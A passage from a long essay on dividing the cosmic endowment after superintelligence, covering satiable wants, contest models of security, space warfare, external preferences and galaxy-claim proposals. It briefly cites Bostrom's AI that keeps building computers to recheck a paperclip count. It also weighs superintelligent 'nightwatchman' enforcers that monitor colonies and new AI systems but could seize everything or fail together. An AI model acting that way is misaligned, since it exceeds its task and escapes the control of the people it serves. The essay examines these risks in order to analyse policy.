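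Bostrom has doubts about the simplest solution, which is to eliminate boredom. Kirkus Reviews quotes a line from *Deep Utopia* saying that this "would incur an ethical cost", because it would take us further from an ideal our attitudes should meet. Someone who watched the same raindrop with fascination for a million years would not be bored, but we might still think something had gone wrong.

Whether people would agree to such changes depends on why they want more. A person tormented by a craving for galaxies might be glad to lose it, as many smokers would be glad to lose their craving for cigarettes. Someone who thinks another trillion years of life would be good has no such reason to give up the desire. They would see a pill that removed it as a way to make them stop asking for something valuable.

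AI could also change people's desires without their fully choosing it. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that a system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create or narrow. If an AI system had trained people to be happy with small shares, their contentment would be weak evidence that the shares were large enough. A company that sold galaxies might instead train people to want more.

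### Whose wants the promise covers

If a promise to satisfy living people covers only the wants they have today, it may leave out goods they cannot yet understand. Many people say they want $10 million or less, and 24 million stars would provide for them many times over. But a guardian who set aside only what a six-year-old wanted would neglect the adult the child will become.

Promising to satisfy whatever people come to want would be far riskier. Anyone could increase their claim by redesigning themselves to be insatiable, and those who stayed easy to please would get less. An impartialist could never know how much of the endowment would be left.

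A person might also change so much that their successor had little connection to them. In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that Bostrom asks what creatures very like himself would want, although beings in the far future are unlikely to share his present values. Bostrom himself says on the podcast Clearer Thinking that our goals depend on our present situation, so a radically different life can seem to belong to somebody else.

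Both of Williams's possibilities give some support to a fixed share. If people keep their present character, a share that satisfies them now may keep satisfying them. If they change beyond recognition, we may not owe it to the person alive today to satisfy the successor's new wants. On a strict person-affecting view, we would have no reason to create that successor for its own sake.

This reasoning is weaker if the change is gradual. An 80-year-old may have little in common with the 20-year-old who started paying into a pension, but we still think the pension is theirs. If a person changed slightly every century, there would be no obvious point at which their claim ended.

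With a fixed share, no one has to find that birthday. The share would belong to the person and to whatever they became, to use as they chose. With perfect storage, the owner of 24 million stars could run a mind on a billion times the power of a human body for about 9 × 10^32 years, or live as an ordinary human for a billion times longer. Those who chose the larger mind would draw on their own share to run it, as parents would to provide for their children.

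Equal shares would also answer part of the LessWrong reply, which objects to letting the distribution of wealth in one decade determine how long people live. Everyone alive would start with the same possible lifespan. But people might still resent dying if a few owners held the rest of the cosmos and could live trillions of times longer.

Their complaint would be weaker if the remaining resources supported new minds with modest shares of their own. Each extra year for an original owner would then use energy that could give someone else a year. A fixed share could be fair even if its owner, like the hospital patients, wanted more at the end. Everyone would need to know from the start that the share was final, because by the time the original owners ran short, others might have been depending on the remaining resources for longer than the universe has existed.

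## Strategic models of the demand for security

A final share is worth having only if its owner can keep it. Someone who wants only a house, a garden and a very long life might also want a whole galaxy for protection. How much protection they need depends on what threatens them. Fires, failed machines and stray asteroids don't get more dangerous when people take precautions, but a rival may respond to each new defence by building a new weapon.

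### Protection against accidents

Suppose someone's only aim is to keep one fixed good, such as their own life, and each unit of resources they spend on backups and repairs halves the remaining risk of losing it. With r units, they keep the good with probability 1 − 2^(−r). The first unit raises that probability from zero to 50%, the second adds 25 percentage points, and the tenth adds about 0.1. The gain never reaches zero, so this person would accept every unit on offer. Bostrom gave a similar example in *Superintelligence*. An AI told to make exactly a million paperclips might keep building computers to check its count, because it could never be completely certain the count was right.

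Such a person would still have almost no reason to fight for more. If one unit is one star, the 24 million stars that each person gets under policy C leave a risk of about 1 in 10^7,200,000. Taking the rest of the cosmos could lower their risk by no more than that, so even a minute chance of dying in the attempt would outweigh the benefit. They would also give up most of their stars if they cared about anything else. If a unit used for something else were worth a trillionth as much to them as their life, they would use only about 39 units for protection.

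Long lives hardly change this, because a little extra protection greatly reduces the risk, as it does with backups of a mind. If each unit of protection halves the yearly risk, one more unit is enough to double the lifespan.

Shared weaknesses are a bigger problem. If a software flaw has a 0.1% chance of destroying every backup at once, ten units bring the total risk down to about 0.2%, and no number of units can bring it below 0.1%. Better software would then reduce the risk more than another galaxy would. Accidents therefore give people with modest wants little reason to reject a fixed share.

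### Protection against rivals

Economists often model conflict as a contest in which each side's spending improves its chance of winning. Suppose two sides spend x and y to win a prize worth V. Neither gets its spending back, and the first side wins with probability x/(x + y), so its expected gain is Vx/(x + y) − x. It should keep spending until one more unit raises its expected winnings by one unit, which happens when Vy/(x + y)² = 1. For the other side, the condition is Vx/(x + y)² = 1. Both conditions can hold only if x = y, which gives V/(4x) = 1, so each side spends V/4.

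Each side therefore spends a quarter of the prize's value for an even chance of winning it, and together they use up half. Their chances would be the same if both spent a tenth as much, but neither can safely cut back alone. If both spent nothing, either could win the whole prize by spending any amount. With n equal rivals, total spending rises to (n − 1)/n of the prize, which is 90% for ten rivals and 99.9% for a thousand.

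Greater wealth doesn't remove the problem, because spending grows with the stakes. Each side in a fight spends a quarter of what the prize is worth, whether the prize is a star or a galaxy.

The two sides may value the prize differently. If the first values it at V and the second at W, they spend V²W/(V + W)² and VW²/(V + W)² respectively, and the first wins with probability V/(V + W). Modest property therefore takes few resources to defend against people who hardly want it. For example, if a homeowner would give a million stars to keep their home and a raider would give one star to take it, the homeowner spends about one star and keeps the home with a probability of 99.9999%.

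Defending the home takes far more resources if the rival fears the homeowner, because the rival is then fighting for its own safety and may value victory as much as the homeowner does. If both would give a million stars to win, each spends 250,000.

Fear could push spending on weapons even higher. The model assumes that people give up something they value to build weapons, but people who already have everything else they want may have no better use for their spare stars. If both sides put everything into weapons, each side's chance of winning equals its fraction of the total. Under policy C, living people could have enough to live lavishly and still have only a 0.01% chance of holding off everyone else. They would need half the endowment for an even chance.

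*Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* warns that police forces and armies that control defensive AI systems might have to settle space to keep up with an attacker who does, even if they have no wish or mandate to do so.

### When defence is easier than attack

Now suppose each unit the defender spends is as effective as d units of the attacker's spending. The defender's chance of winning is dx/(dx + y), and the same reasoning gives x = y = Vd/(1 + d)².

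| Advantage of defence (d) | What each side spends on a prize worth V | Defender's chance of keeping it | Living people's chance of keeping 0.01% of the cosmos if everyone spends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% of V | 50% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 8.3% of V | 91% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1% of V | 99% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% of V | 99.99% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% of V | 99.9999% | 99% |

If defence is 100 times as effective as attack, devoting 1% of the prize to defence makes its owner fairly safe from a rival who values it equally. Living people would need a far larger advantage against an all-out attack by the rest of the cosmos.

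Both sides can spend little even when the defender is unsafe. If attack is 100 times as effective as defence, each side again spends only 1% of the prize, but the defender loses 99% of the time. People whose neighbour could attack them with this advantage would have a strong reason to strike first.

### Attack and defence between stars

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, Millidge (2025) imagines a war between two equally advanced civilisations, one in the Milky Way and one in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. Lasers would strike without warning, but by the time they hit, the information used to aim them would be five million years out of date. Projectiles travelling at 90% of the speed of light could steer towards their targets, but defenders who saw the launch would have more than 250,000 years to prepare, and would only have to knock them off course. Invasion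 ships would have to brake, which would make them easy to see.

Millidge concludes that a war to conquer a galaxy could last for millions of years and use up more resources than the attacker would gain. But a surprise attack might destroy a young civilisation with few resources, and an attacker that hated the defender enough might accept a net loss.

*Is space warfare really defense-dominant*, an unsigned review of the essay, disputes much of the physics but thinks the conclusion is probably right. One objection is that laser beams spread out. At distance L, light of wavelength λ from an emitter of width D covers a spot of radius about 1.22λL/D. At a wavelength of one micrometre, keeping the beam within a circle of radius 300 kilometres in Andromeda would take an emitter about 100 million kilometres wide, or two-thirds of the distance from Earth to the Sun. The review's own figure is at least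 a thousand times larger, which doesn't follow from its formula. Millidge had imagined emitters thousands of kilometres wide.

The review also estimates that pushing aside a billion-kilogram projectile would take about 10^20 joules. At 90% of the speed of light, the projectile carries about 10^26 joules, so the defender would use about a millionth as much energy as the attacker, which is roughly the advantage living people would need in the table. But the estimate allows 4,000 seconds for the push to take effect. A projectile that fast arrives soon after its own light, so defenders who first saw it one light-hour away would have only about 400 seconds left and would have to push much harder.

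The review objects that Millidge assumes the two sides are equal, which makes a stalemate likely from the start. This is its most important objection for the compromise, because under policy C the rest of the cosmos would have 9,999 times as many resources as living people would, and perhaps minds far more capable than theirs.

Living people's rivals might also be much closer than Andromeda. If a habitat drifts at one kilometre per second in an unknown direction, it could be 17 light years from its old position after five million years, so an attacker in another galaxy would have little hope of hitting it. But an attacker five light years away would have information only ten years out of date when the beam arrived, and the habitat would have moved only about twice the distance from Earth to the Sun in that time.

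People who want to stay on Earth could not hide this way because, as the careers organisation 80,000 Hours notes, Earth's orbit is completely predictable. By Millidge's figures for the power of a galaxy's lasers and the energy that holds Earth together, a direct hit could destroy the planet in about a thousandth of a second. People attached to an irreplaceable place are therefore harder to protect.

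### Races for unclaimed stars

Most of the cosmic endowment has no occupants to defend it. Even if property claims survive the arrival of superintelligence, whoever first reaches a distant galaxy may give little weight to someone else's title to it.

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models this race. Colonists send out "seeds", and each one that survives settles a star system, builds up its resources and launches more. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty system, so the first to arrive gets it. Colonists who sacrifice other goals for speed leave more descendants at the frontier. Eventually everyone there travels as fast as they can sustain, and on average only one of the seeds from each system survives to found another colony. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

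Small differences in speed could matter a lot in such a race. Accelerating a probe to 99.9% of the speed of light instead of 99% takes about 3.5 times as much energy. If we ignore the expansion of space, the faster probe reaches a galaxy a billion light years away about nine million years earlier. People who wanted only to secure their promised galaxies would have to use the extra energy too.

How much the race would waste is uncertain. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, so competition can shape their behaviour over many generations. Direct flights like those Armstrong and Sandberg describe would weaken this effect, though competition might still change the colonists' strategies. Hanson acknowledged that his model left out property rights and other forms of coordination. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*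 (2008), he argues that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate.

In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes wasteful competition from a deeper conflict of values. If both sides would prefer to race more slowly or build fewer weapons, they can both gain by agreeing to. But Carlsmith also imagines "locusts", whose only goal is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They would have no reason to agree, because they would value the resource use that everyone else would rather avoid. Anyone trying to protect frail biological humans would also have a weakness that locusts lack.

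Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of control over such competitors. But that control could become oppressive or end learning and experimentation.

### An enforcer on every probe

On Earth, most people don't need a private army because governments protect them and punish thieves. In August 2026, Forethought argued that punishment could not deter crimes between galaxies. Neighbours might learn of a conquest only after millions of years, and they would have little reason to spend resources on a response. Agreements would also be fragile. If Earl on Earth and Andy in Andromeda promised to use resources for each other's goals, Earl might keep his promise for two million years before learning that Andy had cheated.

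Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together when messages took up to about three months to arrive. A message travelling at the speed of light would take more than four years to reach the nearest star.

The paper's proposed solution is to send a superintelligent "nightwatchman" on every probe. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that does little more than protect people from violence, theft and broken contracts. Each nightwatchman would remain more powerful than anyone in its colony. It would monitor large industrial sites and new AI systems, and would let no probe leave without a copy of itself aboard. It would stop colonists from seizing others' property, destroying the universe or creating astronomical amounts of suffering, but would otherwise let them govern themselves. It might also enforce contracts between star systems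 and collect taxes for shared projects.

In the contest model, a guarantor could make the demand for security satiable. Suppose the guarantor commits G units to defending an estate worth V, and an attacker who spends y takes it with probability y/(G + y). The attacker's expected gain is Vy/(G + y) − y, so the expected return per unit spent is always below V/G. If G is at least V, any attack would lose more than it gains on average, so a rational attacker spends nothing and the owner needs no weapons. Living people's safety would then no longer depend on how much their neighbours had, and a 0.01% share could be enough.

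Deterrence would not stop a fanatic or a locust who did not mind the losses. This is one reason for a nightwatchman to prevent colonists from building large forces.

### What a guarantor would cost

Forethought does not estimate how many resources the nightwatchmen would use. If each took 1% of its star's output, enforcement would use a hundred times as much as policy C gives living people. But it would also protect the other 99.99% of resources, so impartialists would have their own reasons to contribute to it.

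Designing the nightwatchmen could also delay expansion, though a century's delay would lose only about 300 galaxies. Forethought notes that a colony with a head start might outrun or overpower an enforcer that arrived later, so the plan would work only if everybody waited.

The hardest requirement is reliability. Forethought wants the expected number of failures across all civilisations and the whole future to be far below one. With 2 × 10^21 stars, even a failure rate of 1 in 10^21 per star would mean two failures on average.

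Living people would need far less reliability than that to feel secure in their estates. Such high reliability matters because of dangers such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the structure of space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. A single colony that caused it, or threatened to, could endanger many others. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate that there is about a 25% chance that vacuum decay can be caused deliberately.

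### The danger from the guarantor itself

A guarantor strong enough to stop every attack could also take everything, so people would have to weigh that risk against the risk of defending themselves. In the contest model, a defender's expected holdings after paying for weapons are Vd²/(1 + d)². With a guarantor that costs nothing but has a probability g of taking everything, a person's expected holdings are (1 − g)V.

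The guarantor is the better choice if g is below 75% when defence and attack are equally effective, below about 2% when defence is 100 times as effective, and below about 0.02% when it is 10,000 times as effective. The easier it is for people to defend themselves, the more trustworthy a guarantor must be. If space favours defenders, the case for nightwatchmen depends less on preventing theft than on preventing harms that private defences cannot stop, such as vacuum decay or mass suffering in someone else's star system.

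Identical nightwatchmen might all have the same flaw. Using several designs would reduce that danger, but Forethought warns that it would also raise the chance that at least one was faulty. If each design has an independent 1% chance of a fatal flaw, a single design used everywhere has a 1% chance of failing everywhere. With ten designs, each used in a tenth of the colonies, the chance that at least one fails is 9.6%. Using several designs is therefore safer if failures stay local, but more dangerous if one rogue colony can destroy the rest.

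The rules might also be wrong. Forethought worries that a code too broad and too hard to change could prevent moral progress, and that rogue groups might rewrite one that was too easy to change. The surveillance would reduce the value of the future for people who care about privacy or self-rule, and a larger estate might not compensate them. The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of space had separated the galaxies, but then nothing would prevent a colony from creating enormous suffering. Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

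*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a similar peacekeeper for Earth. It would prevent invasions, large biological attacks and premature claims to space. The major powers could change its duties only by consensus. If the United States and China could not trust a single system, each might build one to watch the other.

A commenter on that post asks what would happen if negotiations failed and war were no longer possible. On Earth, existing property rights could provide a fallback, but nobody owns other galaxies. If a guarantor promised everyone a safe and comfortable life before the galaxies were divided, people would have less reason to settle for a 0.01% share. Impartialists might therefore offer the guarantee only as part of the agreement that settled who got the rest.

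Another commenter, replying to Forethought's post, suggests increasing everyone's resources tenfold at a time and watching what goes wrong before anyone leaves the Solar System. Going from today's average energy use to an equal share of the Sun's output would take about 13 steps. The trial might expose bad rules or unreliable enforcers while people could still correct them, but it could not show how a nightwatchman would behave after a million years in another galaxy.

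## What living people want done with the rest of the cosmos

People whose estates are safe may still care what happens outside them. They might want distant galaxies left wild, filled with worship, kept free of suffering, or settled only by humans. Giving them a larger private share would not help satisfy these external preferences.

People's wishes for the rest of the cosmos needn't depend on anything they will experience. Those who stayed at home would wait more than five million years to see what settlers had done to the Andromeda galaxy, but they could still object to the plans today.

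Suppose a fraction w of what a person cares about concerns the rest of the cosmos, and the remainder concerns their own life. Under policy C, which gives living people 0.01% of the endowment, the person's estate provides 89% of what they want for themselves if their utility is logarithmic. If others use every remaining galaxy in ways the person opposes, the person gets only 0.89(1 − w) of what they want overall, which is 80% if w is 0.1 and 45% if w is 0.5. Policy A, which gives living people everything, might not help, because living people disagree about what to do with the galaxies.

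Some external preferences are much easier to satisfy than others. Satisfying someone who wants every galaxy left wild would leave an impartialist with nothing. But in the Effective Altruism Forum's *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Fin Moorhouse describes people who need only their own part of the cosmos to be as they want it and the rest to contain nothing they find morally repugnant. A few limits on what others do could satisfy them.

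### Whether these wishes should count

A government could try to avoid the conflict by ignoring external preferences, as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin recommended in 1977. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) explains the idea using Dworkin's example of a law school that excludes black applicants. A white applicant might have a personal preference for the policy because it improves their own chance of a place, and also an external preference for it out of contempt for black people.

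Dworkin argued that utilitarians should count only personal preferences. Utilitarianism is appealing because it gives everyone's wishes equal weight. If it also counts external preferences, your chance of getting a place depends on how much other people respect you as well as on how many of them want it. Dworkin called this double counting. H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring some of a person's preferences undercounts that person. Chang thinks Dworkin's label begs the question, because counting a preference looks like double counting only if we have already decided it shouldn't count.

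Dworkin had a better argument, about a Nazi who wants Aryans to get more of what they want and Jews to get less. Utilitarians believe that everyone's preferences matter equally, so they must think the Nazi's theory is false. Dworkin concluded that they cannot treat the Nazi's wish as neutrally as a wish for a bigger house. Chang replies that a utilitarian could reject a theory and still count it as a benefit when its believers get their way. Chang's position is consistent, but it makes the right policy depend on which false theories are popular.

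The economist John Harsanyi at first excluded only antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He based utilitarian duties on goodwill towards everyone, and argued that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help them hurt another out of spite. He later accepted Dworkin's exclusion of all external preferences.

Harsanyi's original rule would still count most moral convictions about the cosmos, because people who want wild galaxies, or galaxies without suffering, need not bear anyone ill will. It would exclude objections to happy digital minds that came only from envy of those minds.

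Dworkin's rule goes further, but it may not cover preferences about wilderness either. He defined external preferences as preferences about what goods and opportunities other people get, and a galaxy left wild has no people in it. michaelgheller's blog post *Ronald Dworkin, Impersonal-Personal Preferences for Equality of Welfare* quotes a passage in which Dworkin separately describes "impersonal" preferences, which concern things other than anyone's life or situation, such as the progress of science or the conservation of beauty that one will never see. Wanting a distant galaxy left alone fits that description well.

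His argument about the Nazi could still apply if the wish for wilderness comes from a moral theory that utilitarians reject. But the impartialists' wish to fill galaxies with happy lives isn't a preference about their own lives either. If a government counted only the personal preferences of people now alive, it would have no reason to do anything with most of the cosmos once their estates were secure. Impartialists therefore have to argue that their moral view is correct, and people who want wilderness can do the same, so excluding external preferences doesn't settle which of them is right.

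It could still protect minorities. Chang points out that if utilitarians count hatred, the hatred of a large enough majority can always justify persecuting a small enough minority. Living people could become a very small minority. With logarithmic utility, their estates under policy C give them a combined 6 × 10^11 units. If the rest of the cosmos supported 3 × 10^45 digital minds, and each lost just 3 × 10^−34 units from disliking those estates, their combined loss would outweigh living people's gain.

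### Two groups and one galaxy

Even if a society lets people make their own private choices, their preferences about each other can cause trouble. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that no rule for making collective decisions can meet two modest requirements for every possible set of preferences. The first is that society should never choose an option if everybody prefers another available one. The second is that at least two people should each be able to decide one private matter for themselves.

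Sen's example was about who, if anyone, should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, but the same conflict could arise over a galaxy. Suppose preservationists and settlers rank three options.

| | Preservationists | Settlers |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody lives there | Preservationists live there |
| Middle | Preservationists live there | Settlers live there |
| Worst | Settlers live there | Nobody lives there |

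The preservationists want the galaxy left empty, but if someone has to live there, they would rather do it themselves because they would do less damage. The settlers would enjoy living there, but they would be even happier if the preservationists did, because they think the experience would persuade the preservationists to stop objecting to settling other galaxies.

If each group chooses for itself between living in the galaxy and leaving it empty, the settlers choose to live there and the preservationists choose to leave it empty. Respecting both choices means ranking a galaxy of settlers above an empty one, and an empty one above a galaxy of preservationists. But both groups would rather have the preservationists live there than the settlers. These rankings form a cycle, so any decision either overrules a group's choice about its own life or rejects an option that both groups prefer.

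A contract might help if the preservationists promised to live in the galaxy in exchange for the settlers staying away. Both groups would prefer this to having the settlers move in. But once the settlers had gone elsewhere, the preservationists would want to leave too, so someone would have to force them to live in a galaxy they wanted to leave empty.

The circle disappears if each group cares only about where it lives. The settlers would move in and the preservationists wouldn't mind. Sen himself concluded that people who value liberty may sometimes have to reject a unanimous preference.

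Two critics replied that liberalism protects a choice only when it doesn't affect anyone else's welfare. Sen objected in 1971 that this would protect people's freedom only as long as nobody minded what they did. Liberals typically face cases where someone wants to read a book, wear a dress or express a view that other people, perhaps everyone else, think they shouldn't.

Epsilon-magnanimity faces a similar problem, since it covers only values that others have little objection to, apart from the resources those values use. Suppose each of 8.3 billion people has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of strongly objecting to some use of a galaxy. On average there would be about eight objectors, and the chance of none would be 0.025%. People would therefore have to agree on which objections count.

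People might not agree on what they are choosing between, since some may see wilderness where others see unused fuel. According to the science blog Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that Sen's conflict can still arise when people understand the same options differently.

### What the public thinks

Most surveys about space cover the Moon and Mars. CBS News (2025) polled 2,404 American adults and found that 67% favoured sending astronauts back to the Moon and 33% opposed it. In the same poll, 65% supported missions to Mars, according to The Independent's *Growing number of Americans want astronauts to visit Mars*.

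Fewer people take sides when they can say they are unsure. YouGov's *Space and Aliens* (2026) surveyed 1,105 American adult citizens in April and found that 19% opposed sending astronauts to Mars and 29% were not sure, which leaves about half in favour. In YouGov (2023), 65% of men and 50% of women supported a Mars mission.

People can support a space mission without considering it a priority. Pew Research Center (2023) surveyed 10,329 American adults and asked roughly half of them how important it was for NASA to send astronauts to Mars. Of those asked, 11% considered it a top priority, 45% an important but lower one, and 36% not too important, while 8% thought NASA shouldn't do it at all. Napolitan News Service's *Colonies on the Moon or Mars in 50 Years?* (2026) reports that only 35% of American voters think colonies in either place are at least somewhat likely within 50 years.

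A few studies come closer to asking how people should use space. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,035 Australians and found that 53% of Generation Z and 66% of Generation X and baby boomers wanted space to provide shared global benefits rather than be privatised. In the Royal Society's *Public Dialogue on Space*, run by the polling company Ipsos, participants discussed the issues at length and suggested protecting some areas for conservation or research, and issuing licences that regulators could withdraw from companies that broke the rules. They often found long-term projects, such as solar power from space, easier to justify than mining finite resources.

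Experts disagree too. *The Future of Space Activities and Preservation on Mars* (2023) gathered arguments from an expert panel. One was that governments should support scientific exploration of Mars but not settlement or mining. Another was that settling Mars could be a rational defence against long-term threats to Earth.

These results are weak evidence of what people want done with other galaxies. The US National Academies warn that opinions are hard to measure on subjects that don't interest people much, partly because people may be reluctant to admit that they have no opinion. The surveys suggest that many people have some external preferences about space, but don't show what they would give up to satisfy them.

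### The main positions in space ethics

Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, propose preserving Earth and its surroundings for humans and other life from Earth, while turning the rest of the accessible cosmos into whatever has the greatest moral value. The preserved region might be the Solar System or, as in Bostrom's version, the whole Milky Way. Baum and Owe find the case for this division strong but not definitive, and leave open what the rest of the cosmos should be optimised for.

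The division would suit people who want to save Earth, but not those who want the whole cosmos left as it is. Some environmental philosophers value natural processes even where nothing lives, because those processes created everything in the universe, including life. Others think it is arrogant to impose Earth's ideas of value on other worlds. Lindquist (2022) argues that places like Mars have moral status because they are irreplaceable and do not exist to serve any outside purpose. On this view, altering Mars so that life from Earth could live there would be wrong without strong enough reasons.

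Baum and Owe reply that it is almost unthinkable that turning Earth into another dead planet would be good, and that turning dead planets into Earths seems clearly good. G. A. Cohen's argument for keeping valuable things that already exist supports only the first judgement, since someone could cherish both a living Earth and a barren Mars. But it is harder to believe that leaving 20 billion galaxies untouched is more valuable than all the lives they could support.

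People who want to settle space also disagree about who should live there. *The nutshell kings* (2022) defends human settlement against sceptics and calls for more work to win public support. Moorhouse describes a "humanity forever" view, which holds that a great future must be recognisably human. On this view, a future run by AI successors might seem empty even if nothing in it was morally offensive. Others think a great future must be radically different from humanity today. Moorhouse's example is Dan Faggella, who hopes for a "worthy successor" to humanity. People on both sides want to prevent an AI catastrophe, but they might disagree profoundly about what should come afterwards.

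### Paying people to consent

Impartialists could offer people larger estates in return for dropping their objections. With logarithmic utility, compensating someone for a moral loss of one unit of utility requires making their estate 2.7 times as large. Doing this for everyone would raise living people's share from 0.01% to 0.027% of the endowment. If the loss were five units, their share would have to rise to 1.5%. If it were more than 9.2 units, even the whole endowment would not be enough.

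Offering extra resources in exchange for consent works even less well with people whose utility is 1 − 1/c. Their estates already give them almost everything they want for themselves, so extra galaxies are worth practically nothing to them. Their satiability makes them easy to satisfy, but it also makes their consent almost impossible to obtain with resources.

Impartialists might do better by changing how they use their own galaxies. For example, they could win the consent of people who worry about digital minds by promising to treat those minds well. In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that even a minority could bargain for considerably better treatment of digital minds, if everyone else would give up little by agreeing. But some people would see any offer as a bribe, especially if they thought the planned use was seriously wrong.

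### Reserving regions

Baum and Owe trace their idea partly to the "planetary parks" of Charles Cockell and Gerda Horneck, which would keep regions of other planets in their original state while people settled elsewhere. People could set aside galaxies in a similar way. If astronomers recognised a thousand kinds and people preserved a thousand examples of each, the reserves would take up a million galaxies, or only 0.005% of those within reach.

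People who want as much wilderness as possible would be unhappy with that. But more than 95% of the galaxies we can now see are out of reach, so people who only want most of the visible universe left wild will get their wish whatever humans do with the rest.

Groups that want to fill galaxies with worship could also have regions of their own. If they always wanted more, though, they would compete with impartialists for the rest, like anyone else with a linear preference.

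Reserves do not satisfy people whose wishes cover every inhabited place. Someone who cares about suffering will not accept a region where it is forbidden if it continues everywhere else.

### Banning the worst uses

A ban on extreme suffering would have to apply everywhere, and there is a modest precedent for universal limits in space. According to SAPIENS, Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires countries to avoid harmful contamination of the Moon and other celestial bodies. NASA's planetary protection office aims to preserve scientists' ability to study other worlds "as they exist in their natural states". But a rover has drilled a hole 1.6 centimetres wide in Mars, and it is unclear how much change would be too much.

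How much an impartialist loses from a ban depends on what it forbids. They would lose almost nothing from a ban on torture. A ban on digital minds, which might please people who want the cosmos kept human, would reduce the number of possible lives from at least 10^58 to about 10^35 on Bostrom's estimates. If each life is equally valuable, that leaves about one part in 10^23 of the value, so an impartialist would much rather give up half of all galaxies than accept the ban.

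Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that majorities may forbid things that they value little but minorities value highly. Suppose 51 people would each give up one star to prevent a use of distant galaxies, and 49 would each give up a million stars to allow it. The 51 would win a simple vote. Requiring unanimity would let any one person block an agreement and demand payment. People may also vote to show loyalty to their social group rather than because they have thought about the question. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that giving people what they want can lead to a very different result from combining their best judgements about what is right.

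Dworkin's distinction could help keep bans narrow. Beings who suffer torture have a strong personal preference for it to stop, so a government could forbid torture without counting anyone else's disapproval. It could not use the same reasoning to ban happy digital minds.

### Threats against what people care about

Caring about what others do also exposes people to extortion. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice does not. Alice threatens to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he does, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

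Bob cares about animals outside his estate, so guards can't protect everything that matters to him. Alice can threaten to mistreat animals in any galaxy where she can keep them. Suppose doing so would use up one of her stars, and Bob would give up a thousand of his to prevent it. She could demand almost a thousand stars and then threaten him again. A firm policy of never giving in would give her less reason to try, but she might not believe him until she had carried out a threat.

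Even a few carried-out threats could be disastrous if resources can produce harm more efficiently than good. If a star's energy could do 100 times as much harm as good, using 1% of all resources to carry out threats would cancel out the good from the other 99%. People with the right moral views might also be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill say little has been published on threats, partly because writing about them might encourage them. They think it is worth trying hard to prevent threats, even if that means giving up a lot.

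An enforceable ban on cruelty would protect Bob, because he could ignore a threat that Alice had no way to carry out. Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that it would last. A narrow ban would still allow threats to do something legal. For example, a developer with no interest in a beautiful galaxy could announce plans to settle it just so that its admirers would pay to keep it wild. Turning the galaxy into a reserve would stop the developer, but also shut out anyone who wanted to live there.

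## Scenarios and proposals for dividing cosmic resources

Reserves and bans would still leave billions of galaxies without owners, and someone would have to decide who gets them. A few writers have described how a division might work. Events are unlikely to follow any of these descriptions closely, but working through the details can reveal problems that are easy to miss in a general principle.

### Galaxy claims in *AI 2040*

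The most detailed scenario is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. By 2035, a citizen's dividend reaches $1.6 million per person a year, adjusted for falling prices. Once superintelligent AI exists, it helps governments plan how to settle space.

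Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team left this last part out of the main story and put it in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. They worried that policymakers in Washington would find auctions for galaxies too weird.

According to *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality*, the plan distributes claims to space resources widely and lets people trade them for assets on Earth. Some people buy up others' galaxies, so ownership of the cosmos ends up reflecting who was rich before advanced AI. The supplement suggests a waiting period before anyone can sell, but calls even that somewhat paternalistic. It also raises the possibility of releasing 10% of the resources now, another 10% after a century and another 10% after a millennium. The epilogue includes a plan to give 10% to people who behaved altruistically.

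Policy C, by contrast, gives living people only 0.01% of the endowment. If living people owned nearly everything, impartialists would have to buy galaxies from them or persuade them to use their galaxies well. The right to sell would help, because someone content with a few million stars could sell the rest of their share to an impartialist, though they could also sell it to a collector.

The altruists' share would help impartialists only if it went to real altruists. Suppose one living person in a thousand qualified for it, and everyone divided the other 90% equally. Each person who qualified would have about 110 times as much as each person who did not. With logarithmic utility, this would raise their utility by only about 6%. Someone with a linear preference for owning galaxies would consider it 110 times as good as an ordinary share, so the people who most want galaxies for themselves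 would be among those with the strongest reason to fake altruism. According to the LessWrong post, the scheme would also probably be easy to game, and people afraid of permanent inequality would be unlikely to respond by being good and hoping for a reward.

Governments might divide space among themselves before individuals receive anything. In an example from Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, the United States and China agree to split future resources while neither knows which of them could otherwise seize everything. An equal split of 20 billion galaxies would give each American about 29 and each Chinese citizen about 7, and leave none for the other 6.5 billion people. Giving each of those people 24 million stars, as policy C would, would take only 0.008% of the endowment, but they would not be represented in the negotiations. In *AI 2040*, other countries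 get a share of the wealth from AI but little say over the rules.

### Whether people should be able to sell their share

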